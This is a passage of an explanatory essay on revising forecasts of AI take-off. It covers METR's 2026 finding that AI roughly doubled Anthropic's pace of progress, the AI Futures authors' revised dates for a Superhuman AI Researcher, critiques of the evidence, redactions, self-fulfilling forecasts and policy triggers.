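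A stronger revision improves the score more if it is right and worsens it more if it is wrong. With three outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three, so lower is better. If progress is rapid, the original forecast scores 0.96, the weak revision 0.68 and the strong revision 0.35. If progress is slow, they score 0.56, 0.85 and 1.26.

The rule gives the wrong result if people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a staff survey appears a week later and reflects the same new model as the investigators' report. If the office treats the survey as independent and applies the strong reading again, the probability of rapid progress rises to 81%. The rule also can't raise the probability of a scenario that started at 0%, so the office should reserve a few per cent for futures it hasn't described.

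### What METR found at Anthropic

The report in this example resembles the one METR published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, internal surveys of staff, and records of how much code AI was writing. They also interviewed about fifteen important members of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

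METR's main estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

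METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it, but is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely makes major contributions by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change. METR saw nothing likely to block further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about that because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

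Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to such a survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them.

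A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it requires a far larger boost to the researchers. She now works at METR, but she didn't work on this study or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to do all the accelerating. When compute contributes half as much as software, software must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, and when they contribute equally it must improve 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
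2. Better software needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times.

That is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. The match offers limited reassurance because one figure depends on a very simple model and METR gives the other little weight. If labour mattered somewhat more than experiments, the same acceleration would need a much smaller boost.

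### How the AI Futures authors responded

Five days later, the AI Futures authors published a revision, warning that they had written it quickly and might have made errors. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since a multiplier of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

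Their model had not expected this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026, and the authors had published those settings less than three months earlier. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other ways to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
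| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
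| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can drive a take-off | Some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

When the authors also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the full model's date moved later. Most of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been growing even faster than that.

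All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They agree about SAR more than they did in August, but their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The six methods are less independent than they look, because most of them start from the same facts about one company, Anthropic. Several rely on METR's estimate, and others on figures from Anthropic or its staff. If Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, most of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

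The filtered model also fails to account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that match the evidence makes sense if the model is right and history has taken one of its unusual paths, but a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in a model that gave the evidence a 4% chance, and 20% in a different model that gave it a 30% chance. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence in the first model should fall to 35%. The authors looked for flaws in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

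Other researchers also revised their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. She also reports that the researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

### Is the doubling real?

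The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, and big runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main part. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the unpublished evidence.

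Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models rather than its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's can both be true, because companies can buy more of inputs besides training compute.

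In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantifies his doubts about well-specified tasks. Benchmarks favour tidy problems because they need answers that a computer can mark. On real work inside the companies, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for impossible tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the figures in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

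A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real tasks also doubled in length every four months, they would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months and stay 20 months behind the benchmark. If they doubled once a year, reaching today's figure would take five years. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts would predict.

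This may deserve less weight because the series covers only five months and researchers probably give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. *AI 2027* also predicted some gap between benchmark tasks and real ones, though not one this large.

Naam's data and METR's finding conflict less than they seem to. An assistant that fails at most long tasks can still help a researcher who checks its work and discards the failures, and METR says most of the speed-up comes from assistance. Naam's numbers are a stronger objection to the forecast of SAR in 2027, because an SAR has to do the whole job without people, and nine minutes is far short of that.

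Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028. Small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift the predicted dates a lot, and past observations are noisy, so he also rejects any plan that fails if AI takes longer.

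Mowshowitz also asks what people had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Probability theory supports the complaint. Someone who is 80% sure that a report will raise their forecast to 50% can't consistently hold a forecast of 30% today, because 0.8 × 50% is already 40%. But a forecaster who gave the finding a 4% chance should revise their forecast a lot when it arrives.

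### Old reports, full scales and hidden evidence

The November revision replaced forecasts that were less than three months old. Official documents can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had sped up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR later saw a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company estimate of 1.7, published with the model Haiku 5.5, also went out of date once METR included newer models that the public hadn't seen.

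Tests also become less useful for comparing forecasts as AI scores approach the maximum. On FrontierMath, a score of 94% leaves only six points for improvement, so a forecaster who expects AI to become slightly better at mathematics and one who expects it to become vastly better will predict almost the same score. METR noticed a related problem, which was that progress in AI's mathematics scores hadn't sped up much even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A combined index such as AECI stays useful for longer because its makers can add harder tests, but readers then have to rely on how the makers connect the old scale to the new one.

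Private evidence is harder to deal with. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could state its conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it applies to nearly all the evidence that would settle the dispute.

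METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Mother Jones notes that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence didn't find it easy to interpret. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, includes METR's statement that most, but not all, of the staff on the project believe in the doubling.

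Someone using Bayes' rule can still update on the redacted report, but has reason to choose weaker likelihoods. METR's willingness to put its name to a conclusion is evidence, though weaker evidence than the data would be. How much weaker depends on how far the reader trusts METR.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a take-off forecast can change what it predicts. If companies read that an SAR is likely in 2027 and agree to slow down, it may not arrive then, and the forecasters will look wrong because companies acted on their forecast.

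Suppose an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall forecast is 55%. If publishing that forecast raises the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the overall forecast falls to 40%, although neither conditional forecast has changed.

A slowdown is a real possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

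Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Marcus calls material like *AI 2027* practically marketing for AI companies, because investors who believe AGI is near will give those companies more money. More money buys more computing power, which speeds up progress. A government that fears a rival's take-off might likewise rush to start its own. It's hard to tell whether forecasts do more to slow AI development or to speed it up.

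The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it stays meaningful however people react to it. A government deciding whether to intervene can use it to see what would likely happen without a slowdown. But it isn't a forecast of what will happen, and headlines will usually omit the assumption. Publishing the probability of a slowdown and the forecast if one occurs beside the original number could fix this.

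### Schedules, interim updates and triggers

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to revise their forecasts every quarter. Regular dates stop authors from publishing only when the news suits them and let readers compare changes over equal intervals. The labels "Q2.5" and "Q3.5" suggest that the schedule has already slipped, but three updates in about seven months is a good record.

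Frequent revisions can also reveal habits, such as reacting too slowly to evidence. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In April, August and November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, which could mean they had been reacting too slowly. But if each direction is equally likely, three moves in the same direction will happen by chance a quarter of the time, and both men had moved their dates later during 2025.

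The leaders of the International AI Safety Report decided within a year that an annual edition was too slow. They published the first in a series of shorter Key Updates in October 2025, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Since January, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A short update can correct numbers like these without changing the main report. But someone reading only the main report won't know it is out of date, so the publisher should put a link to the latest update on its first page.

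Fixed dates will still miss sudden news. Triggers, which are stated events that oblige somebody to act or revise, can help. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The policy shows that a precise trigger can still be hard to apply. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just below the threshold of 2. The public estimate of 1.9 has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data couldn't establish whether the company had crossed the threshold. A better rule would take effect once the probability of having crossed it reached a set level, such as one in three. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. It told prospective investors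 in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and said in a later filing that it had. According to Rodriguez, the company hasn't announced what it will do and says it is evaluating the implications.

Forecasters can attach triggers to their probabilities, which costs them much less. Before METR studies another company, the office in the earlier example could publish a table like this one:

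| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Chance if progress is slow | Chance if moderate | Chance if rapid | New probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 21% |
| Above 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 55% |

The office would then be committed to lowering its forecast from 20% to 4% after a weak result, the revision that people who expect a rapid take-off are most tempted to skip. A middling result would hardly change the forecast, so nobody could present it as a breakthrough for either side. Critics could also object to the likelihoods before knowing which answer those likelihoods would favour.

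Triggers need measurements that outsiders can see. In late November OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also proposed using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity has no maximum score that a model can reach, as an exam does. But predicting text well is different from running a research programme, so a forecaster who shares Naam's doubts would also want companies to publish records of real work.
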